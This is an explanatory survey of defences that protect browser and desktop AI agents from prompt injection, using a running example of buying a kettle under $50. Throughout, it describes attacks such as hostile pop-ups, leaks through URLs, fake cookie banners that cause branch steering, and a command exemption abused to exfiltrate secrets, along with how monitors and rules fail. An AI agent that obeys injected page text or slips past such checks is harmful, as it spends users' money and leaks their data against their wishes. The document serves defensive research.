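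Villa and colleagues examined 90,408 pieces of untrusted content on 5,664 saved pages to find out how often the method would be exposed. Only 1,086 of them (1.2%) contained something the agent could click or fill in, and in 94 of those cases no warning sign came first. Those 94 are 8.7% of the pieces the agent could act on and about 0.1% of all the pieces, which is the gap the researchers report. The 8.7% figure is more relevant to an attack, because an attacker can choose where to write. Most of the 94 were ordinary links, which can't change anything by themselves on a well-built site.

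The main test used GPT-5.4-mini as the agent on WebArena, with three kinds of hostile pop-up. An attack counted as successful if the agent interacted with the malicious content.

| Condition | Attack success without Prismata | With Prismata | Task success without Prismata | With Prismata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | – | 29.9% | 26.6% |
| Offer of a shortcut | 63.9% | 2.1% | 11.2% | 24.4% |
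| False notice that the task is complete | 92.5% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 24.8% |
| Instruction to ignore the user's request | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.9% |

Prismata reduced the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%. When there was no attack, the agent completed about one-ninth fewer tasks with Prismata than without it. For attacks that adapted to the defence, the success rate fell from between 65% and 100% to zero, but each attack was tested on only 20 tasks, so the true rate could still be as high as 14%.

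Pop-ups are easy for this defence to handle, because few tasks need them and Prismata can remove them entirely. The results are weaker evidence of how well it handles a hostile review that the agent has to read. Such a review could still persuade the agent to choose a worse kettle, a problem that Villa and colleagues explicitly leave to other defences.

The extra checks are also slow. In matched runs, the time spent on model requests rose from about 1,650 to 4,130 seconds, although Prismata can run some of its requests in parallel. The cost of 20 tasks rose from $1.11 to $1.62, and would have risen more if Prismata hadn't reused its labels on similar pages.

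Prismata works only with text, so an agent that reads screenshots could still take instructions from a picture. *AC4A* (2026) shows how permissions for page elements could cover screenshots too. It places a solid dark box over any part of the page that the agent isn't allowed to use. In one example, the agent may read a record of past games, and the boxes cover only the delete buttons. However, someone first has to write a configuration file that maps the page's elements to permissions.

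Neither kind of element check clearly enforces the $50 limit. Prismata can identify the "Place order" button as necessary for buying a kettle, but it then allows the agent to press the button whether the total is $39 or $54.

### Chrome's four layers

Google launched auto browse, the agent in Chrome, on 28 January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). At first, only paying subscribers in the United States could use it. Kanchwala reports in *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?* that it had reached subscribers in India, on desktop and Android, by October. Parker describes four layers of checks besides the confirmation prompts.

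The first is the User Alignment Critic, a second Gemini model that approves or rejects each action the main model proposes. It receives metadata about the action but no unfiltered web content, so text on a malicious page can't reach it directly. After a rejection, the main model has to find another plan, and if rejections continue, it can return control to the user.

This isolation also limits what the critic can judge. If a review sends the agent to the user's email in the middle of a kettle purchase, the critic should be able to spot the problem from the metadata. But if the agent has put the wrong kettle in the basket, pressing "Place order" still looks like what the user wanted. Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context, but argues that approving or rejecting an action is simpler than planning one.

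The second layer limits the agent to two sets of origins for each task. The agent may read from origins in the read-only set, and may also click and type on those in the read-writable set. In the kettle example, the shop would be read-writable, a review site would be read-only, and the user's email would be in neither set. The agent wouldn't receive the contents of a frame from an unlisted origin, which would exclude many adverts. A gating function selects which origins to add and, like the critic, has no access to web content.

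*The Agent Clicks Approve* describes an attack in which a page leads the agent to approve access on a second site. Under this design, a gate that compared the second site's origin with the user's task should exclude that site from the read-writable set. The gate would be less likely to stop the attack if the task required work on both sites, because an origin set can't separate one approval button from another on the same site.

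The third layer is a fixed rule in Chrome that restricts links the model writes itself to known, public addresses. Without this rule, a hijacked agent could leak private information by putting it in a web address, because requesting the page sends that information to the attacker's server. The rule doesn't cover information that the agent types into a form on a permitted site.

The last layer is a classifier that scans every page for prompt injection while the main model is working. It can block actions that are based on content it classifies as a deliberate attack. Unlike the critic, the classifier has to read the hostile text, and Parker concedes that it won't flag everything.

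Parker gives no attack success rate for these layers, separately or together. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes how the company tests them on thousands of imitation websites, with injections placed in text, images, accessibility labels and WebMCP tools. The test system intercepts the agent's traffic and serves each imitation at the real site's address, so that the model is less likely to detect that it is being tested.

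### How much of Chrome's design is in use?

When Parker described the design in December 2025, Chrome tracked only the read-writable set, so it could restrict where the agent clicked and typed but could not yet separately limit what it read. Soon afterwards, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Chrome with Gemini met the preconditions for stealing content from a frame, the kind of theft that a read-only set should help prevent.

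In the August post *Future Mode Part 2*, Berschadski (2026) wrote that Chrome limits an agent to origins strictly relevant to its task, but didn't mention separate sets of origins for reading and writing. The post also describes controls for employers: rules that stop employees from sending out sensitive data now apply to their agents, and the browsing history marks pages an agent opened in the background.

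The source code gives more detail. Chromium (2025), the open-source project behind Chrome, includes a component that Chromium uses to hold back page changes in tabs under an agent's control. Before the new page opens, the browser goes through these checks:

1. An employer's policy can allow or block the address outright.
2. A safety list can allow or block the move from the current page to the new one.
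3. If neither settles the matter and the new page has the same origin as the current one, the page opens.
4. If the origin is different, Chrome looks for the address on a list of sensitive sites. It asks the user about a listed site unless the user has already approved it.
5. If the site isn't sensitive but is new to the task, Chrome can ask Google's server or the user to confirm the move.

Chromium's default settings turn on the prompts for sensitive sites but turn off the last check, so the agent could move to an ordinary new site without confirmation. Chromium also has a "dark launch" mode, in which the browser requests a verdict from the server but only records it. Google can vary these settings in trials, so a particular copy of Chrome may not match the defaults.

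Some work also seems to have been done on limiting what the agent can read. The code can blank out frames from other sites in the agent's screenshots, but only with a screenshot method that is off by default.

Another check in the code makes an action fail if the tab moves to a different origin while Chrome is deciding whether the agent may act there. A price that rises on the same page doesn't trigger this check.

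The navigation checks apply only when the main page changes, so they don't examine an order that the shop's page sends in the background without navigating. According to The Decoder's *Google's new Chrome AI agent is supposed to book trips*, auto browse is supposed to respect the user's budget. Google's descriptions of its layers don't include a fixed rule that compares the total with that budget, so the limit seems to depend on the models and on the confirmation before the purchase.

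Google uses a different check for agent tasks that run in its cloud. *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes an Action Safety Agent that compares the user's original request, the steps so far and the exact details of the next action. It can ask for confirmation even if the user has chosen "Always allow" for a site. It receives more detail than Chrome's critic, so it may be better at noticing errors such as the wrong quantity in an order. But Google doesn't specify whether it is shielded from hostile page text as Chrome's critic is, and the details of an action could include such text.

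The same system checks shell commands and file edits in two stages. Fixed rules quickly approve routine operations, and a slower check uses a model to assess whether ambiguous or riskier ones fit the user's request.

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* presents SOPGuard, which separates sites more strictly by enforcing the same-origin policy inside BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser. SOPGuard eliminated violations on the paper's own benchmark, slowed the browser by 2.07% to 5.79%, and caused no statistically significant loss of performance on ordinary tasks. It could hinder people more if they often ask an agent to carry information between sites, since the policy restricts that.

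OpenAI's auto-review step and Anthropic's prompt-injection scans and action classifier rely mainly on models. Ammon News' *Google details security measures for Chrome's agentic features* reports that Perplexity has released an open-source prompt-injection detector. Microsoft's prototype Magentic-UI also applies a fixed rule, a list of permitted sites.

### Fixed rules and models as judges

If a fixed rule in CELLMATE's extension blocks orders above $50, it blocks them however a review is worded. A model that judges actions can make mistakes, and *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that attackers can search for them. Even a monitor that denies forbidden actions 99% of the time lets through the other 1%, which an attacker can exploit.

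*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data. This is unproven, but it is based on a long record of broken defences. The paper recommends treating the model as untrusted and enforcing security outside it. Google (2026) likewise tells developers that safety cannot be guaranteed inside the model.

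Rules can also fail, because they can be written wrongly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, which asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown servers. Its developers had exempted a common network-testing command, so Claude Code applied its rules as written and didn't ask for approval when an injection used that command to send secrets from the user's machine.

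A model can write the rules for each task instead. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares this approach, used by the earlier system Conseca, with its own system, FORGE, which requires a complete policy before the agent starts. Code can reliably enforce either kind of policy. But a policy written by a model isn't guaranteed to match what the user meant, and FORGE can't adapt its policy to a task that nobody foresaw. In CELLMATE, people write the possible policies and a model only chooses among them. The model's choice is easier to check than a policy it writes itself, but CELLMATE can't produce a rule that nobody has written.

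Models are most useful for checking actions when there are too many possible actions to list. No developer could write a rule for every button on every shop's site, but a model can usually identify that buying a kettle doesn't require setting a new password. Models will also block some harmless actions, which matters more in longer tasks.

Most of these designs use both, so much depends on whether an attacker's text can reach the part that decides:

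| Check | What makes the decision | Can a hostile review influence it? |
|---|---|---|
| CELLMATE's policies | A model chooses, the user confirms, and code enforces | No, the model reads only the request and the policies |
| Prismata's labels | A model judges each path, and code enforces | Only if the review lies on the path to the button |
| Chrome's critic | A model judges each action | Not directly, but it can influence the action proposed |
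| Chrome's link check | A fixed rule | It can influence the link, but not the rule |
| Chrome's page classifier | A model judges the page | Yes, the model has to read it |

A fixed rule on the order request is the best of these options for enforcing the $50 limit, provided that the shop supplies a reliable total. The rule only has to compare the total with the limit, which requires no judgment at the moment of purchase. A critic and a set of permitted origins can cover the many other things a hijacked agent might try, which have no rules written for them.

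All of these checks have difficulty detecting the harmful use of an action that the task requires. To order the kettle, the agent must be able to fill in the delivery form. If text in a review leads it to enter the attacker's address, the order still goes to the right shop, through the right button, for $39. A rule could compare the address with the one in the user's account, but only if the rule's author had thought of that attack.

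## Can untrusted content be kept from influencing the agent's actions?

The browser checks described so far examine an action after a model has chosen it. Other defences keep an attacker's text away from the model that chooses the action. These designs can guarantee that a hostile product review never adds a step to the agent's task. They protect much less against false facts, because an agent buying a kettle for under $50 usually has to get the price from the page.

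### A planner that doesn't read and a reader that can't act

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes splitting an assistant into two language models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, for example to send email. The quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes data between them.

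Suppose the quarantined model summarises an email. The controller stores the summary under a name such as $VAR2 and gives the privileged model only that name. The privileged model can then tell the controller to display $VAR2 without reading any text an attacker may have written. The one exception is when the quarantined model has to pick from a fixed list of categories. The controller can then confirm that the answer is on the list and pass it to the privileged model, since a word from a known list can't carry a new instruction.

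Willison called this solution "pretty bad", because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. It also doesn't stop the quarantined model from returning wrong values. If the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and the quarantined model looks up Bob's address in notes that an attacker has edited, the privileged model issues the correct command but the document goes to the attacker.

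Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) addresses this flaw for agents that call named tools. Willison explains that CaMeL turns the user's request into steps in a Python-like language, then checks each step's inputs and outputs so that data goes only to the right places. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), who adapted CaMeL to graphical interfaces, explain that each value carries a record of its source and of who may read it. A rule can use that record to block an email sending a confidential document to an unauthorised address, even if the quarantined model supplied the address.

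### Planning for a screen nobody has seen

CaMeL's planner writes the whole program before any component reads untrusted content. This is practical when the program consists of calls such as send_email, which do the same thing every time. For a task on a screen, the planner has to write "click the Buy button" without knowing whether the browser is open, whether a cookie notice covers the page, or where the shop has put the button. An ordinary computer-use agent handles this by looking at the screen after every step, but the planner can't because it must be isolated from untrusted content.

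Foerster and colleagues found that plans for desktop tasks from OSWorld are much longer. CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo, a set of tests for agents with named tools, averaged about 5 tool calls and 4 branches. The team's plans for OSWorld averaged 41 calls and 40 branches in 213 lines of code. Roughly half the steps in a plan were fallbacks that a given run never used.

Their system, CaMeL-NOVA, organises a plan around a repeated sequence:

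1. **Observe.** A quarantined vision model describes the current screen.
2. **Verify.** A quarantined language model compares the description with a condition that the planner wrote in advance, such as "a cookie notice is visible", and returns a verdict.
3. **Act.** An interpreter, which is ordinary code, follows the branch for that verdict. If the branch contains a click, the vision model supplies the coordinates.

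The planner writes every branch in advance and never receives the verdict. The screen only determines which branch the interpreter follows. This gives the agent control-flow integrity, meaning that every action it executes comes from a plan based on the user's trusted request. If a review contains an instruction to open the user's email and the plan has no such step, nothing in the system can add one.

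The planner's instructions also include routines that almost every task needs, such as dismissing cookie notices and recovering from a failed click. These routines helped the agent complete many more tasks. On 60 tasks with up to three attempts each, it completed 11 without the NOVA method and 35 with it.

Foerster and colleagues report that CaMeL-NOVA keeps up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. The figure comes from 109 OSWorld tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without protection in at most 15 steps. Under CaMeL-NOVA, the model solved 62 of them (57%) in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 (28%) on the first. The 28% figure is the better guide for a purchase, since each attempt might place an order. The comparison is slightly unfair to CaMeL-NOVA, because an unprotected agent would probably fail some of the 109 tasks on a second try.

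The paper also reports a gain of up to 19% for small open models. UI-TARS, a 7-billion-parameter model, went from 24.4% to 29.0% on OSWorld, but the protected agent had three attempts per task and the unprotected agent had one. When both had one attempt per task, the protected agent solved 51 tasks and the unprotected agent solved 60.

The choice of planner mattered most, while changing the vision model made little difference. With GPT-5 as the planner, the agent completed 12 of 17 test tasks within five attempts, compared with four with the weakest planners. All these models date from 2025, so a current planner would probably preserve more of an agent's ability.

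### Branch steering

Nearly every plan for a web task includes a step to dismiss any cookie notice. Suppose an advertiser designs a banner that looks like one. The vision model identifies it as a cookie notice and returns the position of the fake button. The interpreter clicks there, and the browser opens the advertiser's page. The banner gave the agent no new instruction, and the agent did only what its plan allowed.

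This is an example of branch steering, a term that Foerster and colleagues introduced. False information makes the agent follow a branch the planner wrote for a different situation. Training a model to ignore instructions on web pages doesn't directly help, because there may be no instruction to ignore.

One way to check the vision model's answer is to compare it with the page's DOM, and another is to ask an independent vision model to judge the screenshot. The DOM check caught six of ten fake cookie notices, and the second model caught five of ten more elaborate ones. Within five attempts, each check also mistook a real cookie notice for a fake one in three of eight harmless browser tasks. With both checks, the agent used 6.6 times as many tokens as an unprotected one, compared with 1.9 times for CaMeL-NOVA alone.

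What an attacker can gain depends on what the plan already contains. A single false answer can send the agent to the wrong site or make the task fail. To divert a payment, the attacker needs a plan that includes a payment, a user who is signed in, and at least two false answers that fit together, such as one about the recipient and one about the confirmation button. Foerster and colleagues consider this combination hard to achieve. But a kettle order already meets the first two conditions, because the plan has to include the checkout and the user is logged in to the shop.

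The missing property is data-flow integrity. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) defines this to mean that untrusted data can't influence which authorised branch the agent takes or dictate the security-critical parameters of its actions. A shopping agent can't meet this definition literally, because the price on the page has to determine whether the agent buys. The paper's system, COBRA, enforces a weaker, more useful property. Untrusted data may select a branch, but the planner has already limited what the agent can do there.

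### Limits on every branch

For the kettle, COBRA would work like this:

1. The planner writes a program from the user's request and from descriptions of sites and tools that the user has approved. One line of the program is a condition: if the displayed price is at most $50, place the order.
2. Ordinary code identifies the branches in the program. The planner, still without any page content, lists the sites, operations and values that each branch may use.
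3. During the run, a quarantined vision model reports the price as a number. If it can't read the price, it must report that instead of guessing.
4. The interpreter selects the branch. COBRA applies that branch's limits along with those of any branch that contains it, and withdraws the branch's permissions when it ends.
5. Two proxies, programs that relay the agent's traffic, compare every outgoing HTTP request and MCP call with the current limits. The HTTP proxy is a modified version of CELLMATE's.

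This design can also stop an attacker from using a review to get their own address into the delivery form. If a task needs a security-critical value and the request neither supplies it nor names a trustworthy source, COBRA asks the user for it before the run begins. The proxy can then reject an order with any other address, if the shop's approved description includes the address field.

Zingrillo and colleagues built STEER-Bench to test these limits. Its 101 tasks range from bank transfers to changes in a patient's dosage, and the researchers ran some of them in several configurations to produce 199 attack cases. Only 74 cases can run on other agents, because the rest involve features those agents lack, such as approved site descriptions. On the cases these agents could run, attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against a standard agent and 89.5% of the time against the plain dual-LLM design.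 None of the 199 succeeded against COBRA. When the researchers switched off the COBRA component that each group of cases targeted, 87.6% succeeded.

The standard agent in this test was UI-TARS, so its 94.4% doesn't predict how a current frontier model would do. STEER-Bench counts an attack as successful if the harmful action breaks the limits in force at that moment, so any system that reliably enforces its limits will score zero. COBRA's zero still shows that its planner wrote tight enough limits for these cases, because the researchers tested the whole process from request to outcome. The result doesn't cover attacks that stay within the limits, such as steering the agent to a worse kettle at $49.

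### What the limits cost

COBRA keeps 97% of the plain dual-LLM design's success on tasks without an attack, and it wrongly blocked a legitimate action in four of 138 such runs. But the plain design is already less capable than an unprotected agent. A separate test on 361 OSWorld-MCP tasks, with up to five attempts each, compares COBRA directly with unprotected agents:

| Unprotected agent | Tasks completed | COBRA with | Tasks completed |
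|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS | 23.5% | GPT-5 as planner, UI-TARS as reader | 36.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 42.1% | Kimi K2.5 in both roles | 25.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51.0% | Claude Sonnet 5 in both roles | 38.8% |

The gain in the first row comes from adding GPT-5, a much stronger model than UI-TARS. When the same model filled both roles, COBRA completed about a quarter fewer tasks with Claude Sonnet 5 and two-fifths fewer with Kimi K2.5.

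Much of the loss comes from planning without seeing the screen. In a variant called fused planning, the planner writes five plans with different strategies and merges them into one long program. With GPT-5 and UI-TARS, this raised the number of tasks completed on the first attempt from 78 to 105. It cost $0.59 per task, compared with $0.33 for standard planning with retries.

### Effects that the proxies miss

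COBRA's limits apply only to HTTP requests and MCP calls. An email program that sends messages over SMTP bypasses both proxies, as does a desktop program that writes to a file. The fixed plan still gives some protection. In OS-Harm, the 2025 benchmark of misuse and misbehaviour, 30 of the 51 injection cases used channels that the HTTP proxy doesn't inspect, and all 30 attacks failed because the plan didn't include the injected action. The gap matters more when the user has asked for an email and the attacker only needs to change the recipient.

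Some shops' HTTP checkout requests contain only the item numbers, not the total, so COBRA has to read the total from the screen, and the vision model may confuse the shop's price with one in an advert. Zingrillo and colleagues concede that COBRA can't reliably enforce a limit on the total in that case.

COBRA also needs a sitemap, the list of a site's operations that CELLMATE uses, to distinguish between actions on the same site. Without one, it can only restrict which sites the agent contacts. The researchers tested this with 19 attacks from the WASP benchmark that try to send an unauthorised request. No attacks succeeded with sitemaps, but 14 succeeded without them, all by using a different function of a site the agent was allowed to visit. Two further attacks depended on the meaning of a comment that the agent was allowed to post, which COBRA cannot check with or without a sitemap.

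### One small program for each action

*Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) lets the planner look at the screen again, so that it doesn't have to plan without seeing the screen, but only after covering everything an outsider could have written. In the paper's example, Bob runs an online shop and asks an agent to copy a customer's review into a product's Description field. The page shows the review, an advert, and a form with a Title field and a Description field. Hiding the review altogether would make the task impossible.

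The agent can fail in two ways. It might obey a sentence in the review telling it to use the Title field. Or it might correctly choose Description, but a misleading advert could cause a grounding error that makes it click Title instead. A defence that protects only the choice of field doesn't prevent the second failure.

CaMeL-NOVA has this weakness because its vision model searches for buttons on an unmasked screen. Choudhary and colleagues demonstrated it on a task in which the agent had to upvote a forum post. With hostile content on the page, the agent downvoted a different post in four of five runs, even though control-flow integrity held and the program followed the same branch. Five runs of one task are too few to estimate how often this would work, but they show that a fixed plan isn't enough to keep hostile content from changing what the agent does.

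Both failures can be stated exactly. At each step, let U be the user's instruction, H the history of the run, and o the screen, which has a trusted part o_T and an untrusted part o_U. The agent first generates an action a, such as "type this text into the Description field", and then grounds it in commands ℓ, such as a click and some keystrokes:

a = Generate(U, H, o)

ℓ = Ground(a, o)

Generation integrity requires that, for every o_U an attacker could produce,

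Generate(U, H, (o_T, o_U)) = f_act(o_T, f_end(o_U)).

The function f_end specifies what information the agent may take from untrusted content, and f_act specifies how it may use that information. The system must fix both functions before it reads o_U. In Bob's task, f_end returns the text of the review, v, and f_act always produces Type("Description field", v), so the review determines what the agent types but not where it types.

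Grounding integrity requires that, again for every o_U,

Target[Ground(a, (o_T, o_U))] = Target[Ground(a, o_T)] = d.

Target is the object the commands actually act on, and d is the object the action describes. In words, the commands must reach the Description field no matter what the advert looks like.

### How Secure-CUA copies the review

Secure-CUA tries to meet both conditions by writing a new program, called an action transaction, for every action:

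1. A browser extension covers each untrusted region with a numbered black box. The label on the box gives the type of element and a rough text length, but none of the text.
2. The planner receives the masked screen and writes a transaction that ends in exactly one action.
3. An interpreter runs the transaction. If the program asks a question about a box, an isolated model reads that region and answers in the format the program specified.
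4. A grounding model finds the target on the masked screen. It receives the description of the target but not the text to be typed.
5. The runtime, the trusted program that controls the browser, clicks the field and inserts the text. It also covers that text on later screens, so the planner doesn't read the review once it is in the form.

For Bob's review, the whole transaction could be two lines:

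```
text = query(7, "Copy out this review.", str)
emit(Type("the Description field", text))
```

The interpreter receives only a sealed reference to the review. The program can compare this reference with a fixed phrase, store it, type it into a field or return it to the user. It can't use the reference to describe a target or write another question, so an instruction inside the review remains text to be copied.

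Just before clicking, the runtime compares the current masked screen with the one the planner used, and cancels the action if they differ. This helps when a page changes while the model is reasoning. An animated advert would cause false alarms if the screenshots were unmasked, but it shouldn't here because a black box covers it.

### The 6,000 runs

Choudhary and colleagues tested Secure-CUA on 400 WebArena tasks, split evenly between a shop, the shop's administration pages, a forum and GitLab. They ran every task five times with each of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Over these 6,000 runs, Secure-CUA completed 53.55% of tasks, compared with 55.12% for an unprotected agent and 13.17% for CaMeL-CUA, their name for the design by Foerster and colleagues.

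The average loss was only 1.57 percentage points, but some results changed much more, in both directions. Gemini did better with Secure-CUA on all four sites, by as much as 20.4 points on the administration pages, while Opus 5 lost up to 13.4 points on one site. The researchers suggest that dividing the work helped by leaving the planner with less to process. The choice of model may also have mattered, because the protected agent used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to find its targets, whereas the unprotected agent used its main model. If Gemini was worse than Sonnet at locating buttons, part of its gain came from using Sonnet rather than from the defence.

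The comparison with CaMeL-CUA gives Secure-CUA some advantages. CaMeL-CUA always used GPT-5 as its planner, an older model than the three that Secure-CUA used, and it made one plan per run, which it could not revise. But that restriction is part of CaMeL-CUA's design, and the older planner alone probably doesn't explain a 40-point gap.

Secure-CUA used about 10% more tokens than the unprotected agent but took three times as long, about seven minutes per task, because it makes separate calls to the planner, the isolated model and the grounding model. Users who leave the agent to shop unattended may not mind the wait, but prices are more likely to change during a longer run.

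About one transaction in five included a question about untrusted content, and tasks averaged 11 questions each. Nearly half of the questions required a free-text answer instead of a number or a choice from a list. An agent limited to numbers and fixed choices would therefore struggle with many of these tasks.

### What the proof assumes

Choudhary and colleagues prove that if both kinds of integrity hold at every step, and the agent can act only through the runtime, then both hold throughout any finite run. The proof is by induction. A run with no steps trivially satisfies the conditions. If the first t steps satisfy them, the next step starts from a state in which they still apply, so the first t + 1 steps satisfy them too. Adapting during the run doesn't help an attacker, because the conditions already cover every possible o_U.

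The proof is short because the two conditions contain most of its conclusion. It is harder to establish that the working system meets them, and the 6,000 runs don't show this because none of them included an attack. They measure only how much the defence reduces the agent's ability.

The nearest evidence from attacks comes from *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026). Its system also covers untrusted regions and lets an isolated model answer questions about them. The researchers strengthened the WASP attacks, and none succeeded. The system normally returns only numbers, dates, yes-or-no answers and choices from a list, and the user has to approve any free text. Unlike Secure-CUA, it gives the answers to the main model, which decides freely how to use them.

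Secure-CUA's guarantee depends on several assumptions. The grounding model has to be accurate, since removing a misleading advert doesn't ensure the model finds the right field. The browser and runtime have to be sound. Most importantly, all attacker-controlled content must be labelled "untrusted". If the extension misses one review, the planner reads it like any other part of the page. Even with correct labels, a very small channel remains, because an attacker can change the rough text length shown on a box.

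The guarantee also doesn't cover whether an answer is true. Suppose a transaction has the isolated model read the price in a seller's listing, then clicks "Buy" if the answer is at most $50. If the seller's text misleads the model into answering 39 when the price is $54, the agent makes the purchase. Both integrity conditions still hold, because the untrusted content influenced the action only in the way the program allowed. This is branch steering within a program of a few lines, and stopping it would still require a limit on the outgoing order, like COBRA's.

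Nikolić and colleagues describe a related problem, selection hijacking, in which an attacker uses a false answer to make the agent choose the wrong item from several. If the user wants the best-reviewed kettle, an attacker could plant a review meant to make the isolated model describe every review as positive. Their system asks about each review in a fresh call, so a hostile review can corrupt only the answer about itself. An attacker would need to control a large share of the reviews to change the average reliably. But when the agent needs to pick a single item, one false answer can be enough to make it pick the wrong one.

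### Who would label the page?

For their tests, Choudhary and colleagues wrote the labelling rules by hand. Each rule assigns a label to the page elements that match a CSS selector. The forum needed 18 rules, the shop 24, GitLab 66 and the shop's administration pages 123. Nikolić and colleagues needed 15 to 30 selectors each for GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit, and they expect site owners to write them, since a shop's developers know which parts of their pages display other people's text. OpenAI had already asked site owners to add accessibility labels so that Atlas could use their pages more reliably.

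A shop has a reason to add accessibility labels, because they help an agent complete a sale, but it has less reason to add trust labels, which mainly protect the agent's user. Zingrillo and colleagues are uncertain whether sites will publish the sitemaps that COBRA needs, because some sites depend on human visitors for advertising revenue and others may not want to open their operations to agents. They wrote a program that explores a site and drafts a sitemap. The drafts contained every necessary operation for 18 of 25 tasks on a range of websites and 18 of 26 on a copy of Reddit, so a person would still have to check and complete them.

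A model can also generate trust labels. Nikolić and colleagues removed all the text from a page, so that hostile content couldn't influence the result, and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to identify the untrusted regions from the structure alone. They compared its selections with labels made by hand:

| Site | Untrusted groups of elements missed | Share of all masked groups that were trusted |
|---|---|---|
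| Booking.com | 6.9% | 16.8% |
| Reddit | 0% | 0.7% |
| GitLab | 10.5% | 21.0% |

(The paper gives lower figures, such as 5.8% missed for Booking.com, because it divides by all the groups that either the model or the researchers had marked. The table divides the misses by the groups that really were untrusted, and the unnecessary masks by everything the model masked.)

Masking too much slows the agent down, because it has to ask about content it could have read directly. Missing a region removes the guarantee for that region. Attackers can look for regions the labels miss, so a 10.5% miss rate is more serious than it would be if attacks were placed at random. Prismata, the system by Villa and colleagues, generates labels with the same weakness on a smaller scale. Checking such labels is also slow. In a test of Prismata's labels against human judgment, an expert needed about an hour to label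 a single page.

Designs also differ in which content they trust. Nikolić and colleagues treat a shop's official product listings as trusted, while Secure-CUA's rules mark product names and descriptions as untrusted. The stricter choice makes sense when outside sellers write the listings, but the planner then can't read the word "kettle" on the page and has to query the isolated model to find out which of the black boxes contains one.

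Browser makers seem the most likely source of labels in the near term. Nikolić and colleagues cite an estimate that half of all internet traffic goes to about 3,000 domains, and suggest that a browser could keep a list of trusted sites and use ordinary injection detection elsewhere. Chrome already keeps a list of sensitive sites for its agent, so a list of selectors for the largest shops wouldn't be a big change. However, someone would have to update it whenever a shop redesigned its pages.

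All of these labels rely on the site's owner being honest. If the shop itself ticks a box that adds a $15 warranty to the kettle, the box counts as trusted content, and the planner reads it as part of the page.

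## How is an agent with a whole desktop, local or remote, contained?

Containing an agent with a whole desktop depends more on limiting what it can reach than on interpreting each action, because no single protocol carries all of its effects. An agent buying a kettle in a browser has to send the shop an HTTP request, so one well-placed check can cover the purchase. A desktop agent can also edit files, run shell commands, open other applications and answer the operating system's dialogs. Deleting a file on the local disk sends nothing over the network, and clicking "Allow" in a system dialog can give a program lasting access to the user's documents.

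### What crosses a remote-desktop link

If the desktop is on another machine, the connection to it is an obvious place for a mediation layer. A gateway there can log the input events sent and the images returned, block input, or end the session. Amazon Web Services (AWS) gives administrators separate switches for input and screenshots, so they could let an agent watch a desktop without clicking on it. According to AWS's *Learn more about agents accessing WorkSpaces*, administrators can also optionally store the screenshots and log each tool call.

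The gateway can't easily interpret the traffic it carries. To learn which button a click will press, it would have to analyse the screen image with a vision model, and hostile text on the screen could mislead that model. Keystrokes show that the agent typed "4", but not whether the 4 went into the quantity field or a search box.

Most effects of the agent's actions don't pass through the gateway. When the agent presses "Place order", the click goes through the gateway, but the order request goes directly from the remote machine to the shop. If a program deletes a file in the background, the gateway may not receive a changed picture of the screen. A rule about the $50 total therefore has to run inside the remote machine or on its internet connection.

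Commercial services now give agents software tools as well as screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. Microsoft's *W365 for Agents API overview* describes MCP tools for running commands, managing windows, automating a browser and reading accessibility information. Software can check a named command against a list of permitted ones, and Microsoft includes such a list among its safeguards. But an agent that can't delete a folder by command may still be able to delete it through the menus. AWS added direct MCP calls to its service in June 2026, and its *Announcing general availability of Amazon WorkSpaces for AI agents* (2026) gives better accuracy, lower latency and lower cost as the reasons.

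### Controls on the user's own computer

When Claude Cowork controls a user's screen, there is "no sandbox between Claude and your applications", according to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*. The main control is that Claude asks permission before using each application for the first time. Anthropic blocks some investment, trading and cryptocurrency apps by default, and users can block others. Anthropic's scans for prompt injection also run when Claude controls the screen.

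Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* describes finer limits in the version for Claude Code on a Mac. Approval for an application lasts one session. The agent can view browsers and trading platforms but not operate them, and it can click in terminals and code editors but not type. It has full control of other approved applications. An agent buying a kettle online would therefore have to use Anthropic's Chrome extension, which has different checks.

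While the agent works, Claude Code hides unapproved applications. It also leaves its own terminal window out of the screenshots, so the model can't treat its own output as new input. The user can press Esc at any time to stop the agent. Claude Code intercepts the key press so that a prompt injection can't use it to dismiss a dialog.

Granting permissions by application gives only rough control over what an agent can do. Claude Code warns that approving a terminal amounts to giving shell access, and that Finder, the Mac's file manager, can read or write any file. One application can also start another. In Anthropic's example, the agent clicks a link in an email program and the link opens in Chrome, which the user hasn't approved. Anthropic can keep the Chrome window out of the agent's view but can't stop the link from opening, and opening a link is enough to send data to a server.

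Anthropic runs Cowork's code and shell commands in an isolated environment on its own servers, but says screen control works "without the permission checks that gate other Cowork tools". The tool that can operate the most programs is therefore the least contained. Claude can fetch Slack messages through a direct connection in seconds, but takes much longer through the screen and makes more mistakes. Anthropic advises users to close sensitive files before using screen control, because a screenshot includes whatever is visible, and strongly advises against using it to manage financial accounts.

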